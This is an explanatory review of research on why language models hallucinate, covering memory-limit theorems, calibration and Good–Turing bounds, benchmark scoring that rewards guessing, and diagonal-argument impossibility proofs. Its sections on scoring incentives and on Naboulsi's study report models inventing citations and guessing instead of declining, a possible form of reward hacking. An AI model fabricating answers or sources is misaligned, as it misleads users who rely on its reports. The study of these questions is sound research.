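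For example, with 5 bits of memory per fact, q is 1/32. If the average loss on facts must be no more than 0.105, x* is 0.9 and the average loss on non-facts is about 0.07. Raising x* to 0.99 reduces the loss on facts to 0.01 and doubles the loss on non-facts to 0.14. In both cases, 1/32 of the non-facts get the same high score as the facts, because q depends only on the memory per fact.

If training weights the average loss on facts w times as heavily as the average loss on non-facts, the best shared score is w/(w + q). The last column of the following table gives this score for equal weights (w = 1).

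| Bits per fact | Share q of non-facts with the facts' score | Number per million non-facts | Shared score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500,000 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 31,250 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 977 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.000095% | 1 | 0.999999 |

Each extra bit per fact halves the number of false claims that get through. It also raises the shared score, so the remaining false claims score higher. Which row applies to a real model depends on how much memory is left for random facts, and Guo and Li argue separately that little is left.

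At the optimum, a score threshold cannot remove every non-fact without also rejecting every fact, because all facts and a share q of non-facts receive the same score, x*. A threshold below x* accepts both groups, and a threshold above x* rejects everything. No other calculation on a claim's score can separate the two groups either. The optimal model gives no claims middling scores, although one might expect it to give them to doubtful non-facts, since log-loss heavily penalizes high scores on non-facts. A strict threshold would then remove those non-facts.

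### Accepting or rejecting a claim

In the end, a system has to assert a claim or not assert it. For this yes-or-no version, Guo and Li limit two error rates, the share of facts that the model rejects and the share of non-facts that it accepts. With recall r (the share of true claims accepted) and false-positive rate f, the minimum cost per fact is

r log₂(r/f) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − f))

as long as r is greater than f. Accepting every fact and 1% of non-facts takes 6.6 bits per fact. If the model may reject one fact in ten, the cost falls to 5.5 bits, so forgetting does save memory.

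The formula applies to any procedure that uses only the model's weights and ends in a yes or no, even if the model uses its memory poorly. This includes a threshold on word probabilities or a series of steps in which the model checks its own answer. Such a procedure can trade false positives for forgotten facts, but it cannot reduce both below what the formula allows.

The formula also settles a question about filters unrelated to language models. Pagh and Rodler studied filters with both kinds of error in 2001, but their bound left a constant number of bits per item undetermined, which Guo and Li have now determined. Hurley and Waldvogel applied rate-distortion theory to Bloom filters in 2007, using a single limit on the overall share of wrong answers. When members are rare, such a limit has the same flaw as Hamming distortion for birthdays.

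As f approaches zero, the number of bits needed per fact rises without limit unless r is also zero. A memory that never accepts a false claim must therefore either reject all the facts or grow without bound as the universe of claims grows. Guo and Li express this in terms of filters, stating that there can be no "reverse Bloom filter" that sometimes misses a stored item but never accepts a wrong one. With a finite number of claims, the number of bits needed is finite, though it can be high. Storing 15,145 random strings of 15 letters exactly would take about 58 bits per string.

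### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the log-loss result on strings of this kind, using 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts and all other strings as non-facts. They trained small two-layer Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to give each string a score between 0 and 1. The three sizes of network had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or 0.58, 1 and 2.18 per fact. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random non-facts. Depending on the run, they weighted the loss on facts 0.25 to 8 times as heavily as the loss on non-facts. They trained the networks until the losses were stable, then tested them on all the facts and 200,000 non-facts.

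At all three sizes, the non-facts' scores had a tail that overlapped the facts' high scores whenever the facts' scores were close together. To check the size of the overlap, Guo and Li sorted the scores into 50 bins and calculated the KL divergence between facts and non-facts. It was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for a model with the same losses. The fit was worse when facts had a low weight, because the scores of both groups then spread out instead of gathering at two points. Guo and Li attribute this to the design of the small networks.

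Giving facts more weight raised their scores but also increased their overlap with the scores of non-facts. In one pair of runs, the theoretical minimum memory for the observed losses was 1.61 bits per fact with equal weights and 1.31 bits when facts counted four times as much. By the formula for q, these figures give 33% and 40% of non-facts sharing the facts' score. The theory determines q for a given amount of memory, but not how much memory training will use, and in these runs the heavier weighting of facts reduced that amount. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training emphasise rejecting non-facts.

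The number of possible strings in the test is unclear. There are about 1.7 × 10²¹ strings of 15 letters, but the appendix gives the share of strings that are facts as about 0.003, which would mean only about 5 million strings. Facts are rare in either case, so the comparison with the sparse limit should hold. Guo and Li also repeated the test with shares of 0.03 and 0.3. At 0.03 the excess over the minimum was 12% to 17%, much as before, but at 0.3 it was 40% to 45%. They attribute the increase to a change in how training proceeds. A simpler explanation is that KL divergence no longer measures memory when facts are so common. With equal weights, the measured divergence was 3.86 bits per fact, while storing the whole set exactly would take only 2.94.

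In a second experiment, Guo and Li trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion weights. The training facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs from the Open Library catalogue. The false ISBNs began with four digits taken from real ones, continued with eight random digits and ended in a correct check digit. In all 12 runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and the real ISBNs did no better than the random numbers. In a typical run, the scores on ISBNs had a divergence of 3.44 bits per fact. At that divergence, even an ideal model would give about 9% of the false ISBNs the same score as the true ones.

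Guo and Li conclude that pretraining speeds up learning but does not change how much memory the facts need. The ISBN test is weak evidence for this, because its design removed most of the ways pretraining could have helped. The false numbers had the same opening digits and valid check digits as the true ones, so knowing how ISBNs work would hardly help tell them apart. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the theory describes real identifiers well once it accounts for their common patterns.

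Both experiments also measure memory indirectly. The divergence measures only the information about the facts that is visible in the scores, and the weights may hold more. An excess of 12% therefore means that the networks' scores carry close to the least information needed for their losses, but the networks may waste more than 12% of their memory.

### Why the optimum does not forget

Guo and Li write in their abstract that the best strategy under limited memory "is not to abstain or forget". That conclusion depends on log-loss, because log-loss puts an infinite penalty on giving a true claim a score of 0. In the yes-or-no version, an optimal model may still reject some facts if the limits allow it.

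For a general error measure, the proof obtains the optimal distribution of scores on facts by reweighting the distribution on non-facts. Each score's weight is multiplied by e raised to minus λ times the penalty for giving that score to a fact. Under log-loss, this factor is x^λ for a score of x, so no fact receives a score of 0. Under squared error, another common measure for probabilities, the penalty for giving a fact a score of 0 is 1, and the factor is never zero. Every score that non-facts receive, including the lowest, therefore also goes to some facts. An optimal memory under squared error would forget some facts as well as accept some falsehoods. Accepting false claims is the more general result because it occurs under all three measures, while perfect recall occurs only under log-loss.

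Language models train on a form of log-loss, but it applies to words, not to the truth of claims. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the standard loss as the average of −log p(x) over training texts x, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text. If the training text contains no false claims, none appear in this average. Giving probability to false sentences still raises the loss, since it leaves less for the true ones, but this penalty is indirect. In the experiments of Guo and Li, by contrast, half of the examples at every step were false claims labelled as false. Their results show that training can come close to the optimum under those conditions, but this may not hold for ordinary pretraining.

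The log-loss result describes only models that use their memory almost perfectly. The theorem on the shape of errors applies in the limit and does not specify how close a model's scores must be to the ideal ones if it uses, say, 20% more memory than necessary. A model far from the optimum could make errors of any shape. The yes-or-no formula is safer to rely on because it constrains good and bad models alike, but it gives only the minimum memory required for each combination of errors and does not determine which combination a model will have.

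### Which claims come up, and how they are related

Whether the shared score counts as confident depends on how often true claims come up. In the birthday example, with 5 bits per person, about 11 of the 364 wrong dates share the right date's score. If users ask about true and false dates equally often, and choose the false ones at random, a high-scoring claim is true about 97% of the time, so the table's score of 0.97 is a fair estimate. If every date is equally likely to come up, only about one high-scoring claim in 12 is true, and the best score under log-loss is 0.08. The memory confuses the same dates in both cases because it is too small, but the high confidence comes from giving facts far more weight than their share of all claims.

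The false-positive rate is also an average that counts every false claim equally, whereas many people may ask about one popular misconception and nobody asks about most wrong birthdays of most strangers. A model could use its memory to reject the false claims that users are likely to raise and leave its errors among those that never come up, so that users see fewer errors than the average. They could also see more, because a model that writes its own answers tends to pick claims that score highly, and so may pick the falsehoods it cannot tell from facts.

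The closed-world assumption has less effect on the figures. Without it, some claims absent from training are true, and a model that accepts one of them makes no error. But for facts such as strangers' birthdays, unseen truths are as rare among plausible claims as seen ones, so nearly all the claims that a model wrongly counts as stored are false. Otherwise the assumption favours the model, because it removes the need to guess at unseen facts.

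The absence of patterns is a stronger assumption, which Wang and colleagues also make. Patterns let a model reject many false claims without storing anything about them, such as a claim that someone was born on 31 February. The universe in the theorem should therefore contain only claims that remain plausible given everything else the model has learned, which may be far fewer than all the claims one could write down.

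Unlike the claims in a randomly chosen set, real claims can also exclude one another. For example, a person has only one birthday. If a model checks a single date against its memory and gets a high score, nothing in that score indicates an error. If it checks all 365 dates, about 12 get the same high score, and at most one of them can be right. The result that no calculation can separate facts from non-facts applies to procedures that use the score of one claim at a time. Comparing the scores of rival claims shows that the model's memory cannot identify the right date, and the model could then decline to answer.

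## The view that base models must err but finished systems can decline to answer

Guo and Li assume that training covers every true fact. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech instead study training text that leaves many facts out. Their theorems put no limit on memory and apply to base models, which have learned only to predict the next word. They conclude that a base model that predicts text well will state falsehoods about some kinds of fact. They argue that finished systems need not do so, because later training can teach a model to say "I don't know".

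### Counting the facts that training left out

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 proof deals with arbitrary facts, such as that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. To exclude other causes of error, they assume that the training documents come independently from one source, contain no mistakes, and each include at most one such fact. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of false statements a model makes when it writes without a prompt.

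That minimum depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact found nowhere in training. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates it from the training text alone. The estimate is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, also known as the singleton rate.

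Suppose the text contains ten birthday notices: four for Ada, three for Ben, and one each for Cleo, Dan and Eve. Three of the ten notices have no duplicate, so the estimated chance that the next notice concerns someone new is 30%. If we set aside one of the ten at random, it concerns someone missing from the other nine only if it is Cleo's, Dan's or Eve's, which happens three times in ten. The next notice to arrive is in almost the same position, so it should concern someone new about 30% of the time. Ten notices give only a rough estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of documents. The estimate is the share of notices without a duplicate (three of ten), not the share of people who appear only once (three of five).

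The argument that missing facts lead to false statements depends on calibration. Kalai and Vempala call a base model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. About 30% of real notices concern people absent from the training data, so about 30% of a calibrated model's notices must make claims that are also absent from that data. Almost all such possible claims are false, and the training data doesn't show which are true, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

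For n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last term is tiny for a large training set. The third is tiny for facts like the one about the sandwich, where false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones. But for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 0.82, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. A later version of the theorem fixes this problem.

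A model with unlimited memory would know the birthdays of Cleo, Dan and Eve, so the theorem does not predict mistakes about them. It uses their single notices only to estimate how many other people the text left out. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact in its training text and errs no more often than the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the theorem's minimum error rate by much. That model's errors come entirely from missing evidence, as do the errors on unseen questions in the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

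A calibrated model can still produce text that sounds certain. Birthday notices state dates without hedging, so a model that imitates them will too. The model may give each of 365 dates a 1-in-365 chance, but the reader sees only one date, stated as fact.

The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in training. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually do appear many times, since even an uncited paper tends to be listed in several indexes and on its author's web pages. Yet models were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala name limited model capacity as one possible cause, because the weights must encode many things besides titles. They therefore treat limited capacity as a separate explanation, which their theorem neither requires nor rules out.

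Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which are very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They drew 10,000 film facts from IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate because the models were not calibrated, and miscalibration also grew with the share of singletons. However, the test does not isolate the effect of missing evidence, because a bigram model can join the first half of one film's entry to the second half of another's even if it saw both in full.

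### From recognising true statements to producing them

In the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the result to errors of every kind. They argue that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones will produce false ones.

To make this precise, they set a test. Half of the test statements are valid ones, drawn with the frequencies of the training source, and the other half are false ones, chosen uniformly at random. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones. The base model serves as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each false statement would have if the model spread all its output evenly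 over falsehoods. If m is the share of test statements that this classifier labels wrongly, then

err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output falls among the accepted statements with how often real text does.

Suppose 80% of birthday notices repeat facts seen in training and 20% do not. A model that remembers everything reproduces the seen facts 80% of the time and spreads the other 20% of its probability evenly over every claim it has not seen.

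| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share of test statements labelled wrongly | 10% |
| V/E | Valid statements for each false one | 1/364, or 0.3% |
| δ | Gap between the model and real text on accepted statements | 0 |
| err | Share of the model's statements that are false | At least 19.7% |

The classifier accepts the seen facts and rejects everything else, so it is wrong only about the unseen truths. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. The model's true error rate is just under 20%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

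The proof relates each kind of classification error to the model's output. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E, which is at least its share of the false half of the test. If the classifier rejects some true statements, some of the probability in real text falls on statements below the threshold. The model must give such statements about the same total probability, with δ allowing for a mismatch. The V valid statements can account for at most 1/E each, or V/E in all, so the rest must fall on false statements. Adding the two amounts gives the inequality. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of error occurs in only one half of the test.

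The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small. If a model gives the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor, then rescaling so that everything again adds up to 1, would lower the training loss. The slope of the loss as that factor changes equals δ, so δ is zero at any minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The direct evidence is weaker. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated, but it measures confidence on multiple-choice questions, not the calibration of freely written statements.

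A further version of the theorem adds questions and treats "I don't know" as a valid reply. It applies to random facts, and puts the error rate at no less than the singleton rate minus δ and some small corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That figure leaves out the corrections, which for birthdays are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The corrections total about 2 percentage points with 100 million examples, which leaves 18%, and about 12 points with one million.

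A base model still makes errors when "I don't know" is an allowed answer, because a calibrated model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the training text, and people seldom write that they do not know a stranger's birthday.

The inequality does not depend on why the classifier fails. It may fail because the facts were unseen, or because of what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that cannot represent the pattern or has not learned it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model too small to store the facts in its training data would also misclassify them, and by the same inequality, those mistakes would imply false statements. The reduction is therefore compatible with the memory theorems, but it cannot show how much of a real model's error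 comes from each cause.

### How a finished system can escape the bound

When δ is large, the inequality allows an error rate of zero. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), lecture notes on a class that Kalai gave at MIT, describes the extreme case of a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. Its δ is close to 1, because real text hardly ever consists of that reply. A model that only repeats documents from its training set also makes no errors. In the birthday example its δ is 20%, since it never writes the fifth of notices that concern new people. Pretraining steers away from both kinds of model because they predict text badly. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, has other objectives and can produce a model that is not calibrated.

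Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, which they find in the Scientific American article on chatbots, among other places. Their counterexample is a system with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8 and replies "I don't know" to anything else, so it never hallucinates. In its announcement of the preprint, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI writes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain." In his talk of the same name, Vempala says that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

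The counterexample refutes the strict claim, but a general assistant needs far more coverage, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) calls it, than a fixed list provides. The database must also stay correct. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that abstention can keep errors low only while training represents the world adequately, because a finite past cannot guarantee correctness in an unlimited future. This is a problem for an entry on who holds an office, but hardly for an entry on the symbol for gold. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise holds that some baseline of hallucination is unavoidable. For a system that is free to decline, this can be true only if the system must answer questions beyond what it reliably knows.

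OpenAI adds that a model need not be large to identify questions it can't answer. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This case is easy because the model lacks the whole language. A model that has stored some birthdays and lost others must tell them apart one by one, which also takes memory.

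Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They keep the 2024 framework but drop the requirement that the model be calibrated. Their result depends instead on the model's innovation rate, which is the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. In this framework every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If at most one in 365 is true, then on average at least 364/365 of the innovation rate goes to falsehoods, however the model distributes it. Guessing widely produces mostly falsehoods because they are so numerous, while a model that concentrates on one guess has no basis for choosing it and will almost certainly be wrong. A model avoids hallucination altogether only if it never goes beyond its training data.

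Under this result, Kalai and Vempala's way of avoiding errors still works, but in fewer cases. The database system gives only stored answers, sums worked out by rule and a standard refusal, so the assumption about unseen statements does not apply to its outputs. But a model that merely becomes miscalibrated, for example by favouring some of its guesses over others, makes no fewer errors. Miao and Kearns found a kind of miscalibration that does help. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models overconfident about those facts, and hallucination fell by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in 6 of the 8 configurations they tested.

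In practice, post-training often damages calibration in a less helpful way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that training on instructions and human ratings makes confidence less reliable even as accuracy improves. For example, models trained on instructions are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user. If finished systems can learn to decline, we still need to explain why so many of them guess.

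### Why most tests reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore beats declining, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. The same is true for a model that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may rank below a fair answer containing made-up details.

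OpenAI's announcement illustrates the effect with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the more cautious model's, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the cautious model ahead. Deducting a full point would give the cautious model −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. The cautious model would still score lower than a model that declined every question, because it is right on only 46% of the questions it attempts.

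To remove the reward for guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the preprint lists 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. A target of zero is ordinary scoring. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties.

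Some tests of language models already penalize wrong answers. Horokh and Rizzo mention that Anthropic used a net score in 2026 that subtracted one point for each wrong answer. A fixed penalty of this size still rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% confident, which may be far too low a standard. A wrong birthday does little harm in casual conversation but could be dangerous if a hospital uses it to identify a patient.

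Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, which Kalai calls an open rubric in a lecture. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so neither is best overall. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to adopt this change, arguing that a few hallucination tests cannot outweigh the hundreds that reward guessing.

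### Testing open rubrics on SimpleQA

Horokh and Rizzo report a case study in which Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and compared each model with a version that used a consistency check. Newer models, including Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, have since replaced all four. The version with the check asks the model every question twice, then asks the same model whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

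With ordinary scoring and no rubric in the prompt, the check reduced both hallucinations and accuracy, so the checked models scored lower. The check can replace an answer with "I don't know" but cannot correct a wrong one, so it cannot raise a score that counts only right answers. The same is true of any safeguard that works only by declining to answer.

All four models declined more often when told in the prompt that declining would earn partial credit. Under this open rubric, the checked versions had higher net scores. That result was not guaranteed, because the check helps only if the answers it removes are right less often than the confidence target requires. The check also misses any error that a model repeats, since two identical wrong answers pass.

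The study supports the argument that current scoring penalises a working safeguard and that models already respond to a stated reward for declining. But it changed only the instructions and the scoring, not the training. It remains untested whether training models for open rubrics would make them hallucinate less in ordinary use, where the prompt contains no rubric.

### Disputes over incentives and cost

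The incentive argument involves a long causal chain, since benchmarks influence models only through the developers who train them. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the reward in finished models. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models from before and after post-training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

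Finished systems that could have declined thus made up far more citations than the base models. Naboulsi nevertheless describes reward as only a possible cause. If training had rewarded fabrication, the increase should have been largest where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but this preregistered prediction failed. Training models to follow instructions could also explain the results, because such models will supply citations when users ask for them. The measured rates may also be somewhat too high, because the automated judge sometimes failed to confirm that real works existed. Settling the cause would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

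The models Naboulsi tested almost never declined to answer, even when the prompt allowed it, and Naboulsi attributes this to the class of model. The four frontier models in the SimpleQA study declined more often once they were told they would get credit for it. This difference suggests that a new scoring rule helps only if a model has already learned to decline.

Another objection is that developers can teach honesty directly without changing the benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) acknowledges that some training methods have improved abstention without any change in scoring, but conjectures that they do not help with questions where a model wrongly believes it knows the answer. It says that a training method would refute the view that scoring reform is necessary if, without new scoring, it brought the remaining errors on a suitable abstention benchmark below 10%. Until someone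 runs that test, the evidence supports the claim that scoring reform is useful, but not that it is necessary.

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects on economic grounds. Xing reads the preprint as proof that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, which overlooks its restriction to base models. Xing also suggests that the problem may be unfixable for consumers, and this point does not depend on that restriction. Tangermann reports in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* that Xing thinks AI companies have no economic incentive to fix the problem. A theorem about what systems can do does not rebut this argument, which is about what companies will choose to sell. OpenAI did release a model that declined 52% of the questions on SimpleQA, which partly answers the objection. But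 SimpleQA asks about more obscure facts than most users do, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would meet a refusal in everyday use, or how many refusals they would accept.

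## Impossibility proofs that do not depend on memory

Writers who call hallucination inevitable often cite a proof from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. The proof does not depend on a shortage of memory or gaps in the training data. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, concluded from it that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, size or training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses stronger wording, calling hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible". The theorem is correct, but it is about something rather different from a chatbot's false claim about a birthday.

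### A world of questions and answers

Xu and colleagues avoid the difficulty of defining truth by working in what they call a formal world, a function f that assigns one correct answer to every question. A question can be any finite string of text. Training examples are questions paired with their correct answers, and a model may train on any finite number of them. A model is any computer program that answers every question after a finite number of steps. Its memory and running time have no limit.

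Training changes a model, so the proof treats it as a series of programs, one for each stage of training. A model hallucinates if, at every stage, it answers at least one question differently from f. To avoid hallucination, at some stage it must answer all of the infinitely many possible questions exactly right. By this definition, a slip in arithmetic, a hedged guess and a refusal can all count as hallucinations. Many of these are not confident falsehoods, so "error" is a better word.

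### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose all answers are whole numbers, and four models answer four questions as follows.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **3** | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | **7** | 4 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 7 | **2** | 6 |
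| Model 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 | **5** |
| Truth in the first world | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Truth in the second world | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

All four models err in a world where the correct answer to each question is the diagonal answer, in bold, plus 1. Model 1 is then wrong on Question 1, Model 2 on Question 2, and so on. A model may still be right elsewhere, as Model 1 is on Question 2. Adding a fifth model that answers 4, 8, 3 and 6 does not avoid the problem, because the same construction makes that model wrong on Question 5.

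The full table has infinitely many rows and columns. Every training stage of every model has its own row, so further training only moves a model to another row, which also contains an error. The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length, and Xu and colleagues say it includes all current language models.

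A single error per model would hardly matter, but the second world gives a stronger result. There, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models from Model 1 through the one on the diagonal. In the table, the correct answer is one more than the largest of those models' answers. Model 1 is wrong on every question, Model 2 from Question 2 onwards, and Model 3 from Question 3 onwards. Every model on the list therefore errs on infinitely many questions.

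*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives its own proof of this stronger result, but the proof contains a small mistake. It chooses an answer to question k that differs from the answer given by model number k mod (k + 1). The remainder when k is divided by k + 1 is always k, so the construction guarantees only one error per model. The theorem still holds, because the construction of Xu and colleagues proves it.

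### Whether our world is one of the bad ones

For any list of models, Xu and colleagues' proof constructs a world in which every listed model errs. This does not show that there is a world in which every possible model errs, and none of the worlds they consider is one. The truth function in these worlds is always computable, because a program can find each correct answer by running the listed models and choosing a different answer. That program, used as a model, makes no errors in that world, but it is not on the list.

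The proof also does not show that our own world is one in which the models we have must err. The correct answers in its table are chosen to differ from the models' outputs, whereas a stranger's date of birth does not depend on those outputs. Constructing a world in which every model in the table errs leaves open whether one of them could answer correctly in ours.

Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real world, so errors that are inevitable in the first are inevitable in the second. This would follow if their theorem applied to every truth function, or to the one that describes our world, but they prove neither. Their abstract makes a more defensible claim, that models will hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. A system that had to learn every computable rule would indeed fail on some of them.

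A theorem in their appendix shows how much the impossibility result depends on this demand. Suppose the truth is one of a fixed list of functions that a program can generate. A learner can then always adopt the first function on the list that agrees with every example so far. Each wrong function ahead of the true one gives a wrong answer to some question, and a single example containing that question eliminates the function. After finitely many suitable examples, the learner reaches the truth and never errs again. The list could include every function that a program can compute in polynomial time. The impossibility arises only if the truth may be any computable function, because no program can list exactly those functions.

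Some related results do concern our world. Whether a given computer program will eventually stop has a definite answer, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer all such questions correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses this to show that any model that always answers them with yes or no must err infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing proved impossible. However, the proof doesn't cover systems that can decline to answer. Such a system could avoid all errors by running each program for a million steps, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise replying "I don't know".

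Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are possible but slow. Writing out every string of n letters made of a and b takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which is too many for a polynomial-time model once n is large. In tests between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked five models from the Llama and GPT families for all such strings of seven letters, and every model failed. But the full list has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, and the models could handle thousands of tokens. The theorem concerns large n, so it does not explain a failure at seven. Poor training for such tasks is a more likely cause.

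### Whether "I don't know" counts as an error

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error unless f assigns that reply to the question. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues write that a model may decline any number of questions without hallucinating. But if it answers a question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world.

This is true, but it has the same weakness as the step to the real world. A model that has never seen the sum 17 + 25 and answers 42 is wrong only in a world where addition works differently, and the existence of such a world is no reason to expect an error in ours.

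Xu and colleagues exempt models that use databases, search engines or calculators, because these supply information about f beyond the training examples. For databases, the exemption depends on whether someone fills the database before or after the facts are fixed. A model with a fixed database is still a single program, so one can use the diagonal argument to construct a world in which the model errs. If the facts come first and someone enters them correctly, as in the fixed-database counterexample of Kalai and colleagues, the argument does not apply to the stored answers.

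*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* reaches a similar conclusion to Xu and colleagues but rejects their proof. Its author, Bowen Xu, objects that "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer, and that many questions have more than one right answer. Another objection is that real models read and write strings of limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite and enough data could cover them all. This is correct in principle, and it removes the computability barrier. Data and storage remain a barrier, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and no training set or memory could hold an answer for each.

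### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In another reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and ask how often the errors would come up. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single assignment of correct answers on which every computable model errs infinitely often, so the assignment no longer depends on a chosen list. No program can compute the correct answers under this assignment, because such a program would itself be a model without errors.

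They then define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a question drawn at random from those that users ask. This probability can be tiny even if the model errs on infinitely many possible questions. For example, if half of the questions users ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on, only about one in a million is longer than 20 characters, although there are infinitely many possible questions of that length.

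Their main theorem says that there is a training method that makes the hallucination probability as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are and however users choose their questions. It has three conditions:

- the training questions come independently from the same distribution as the users' questions;
- every answer in the training data is acceptable;
- there are enough training examples.

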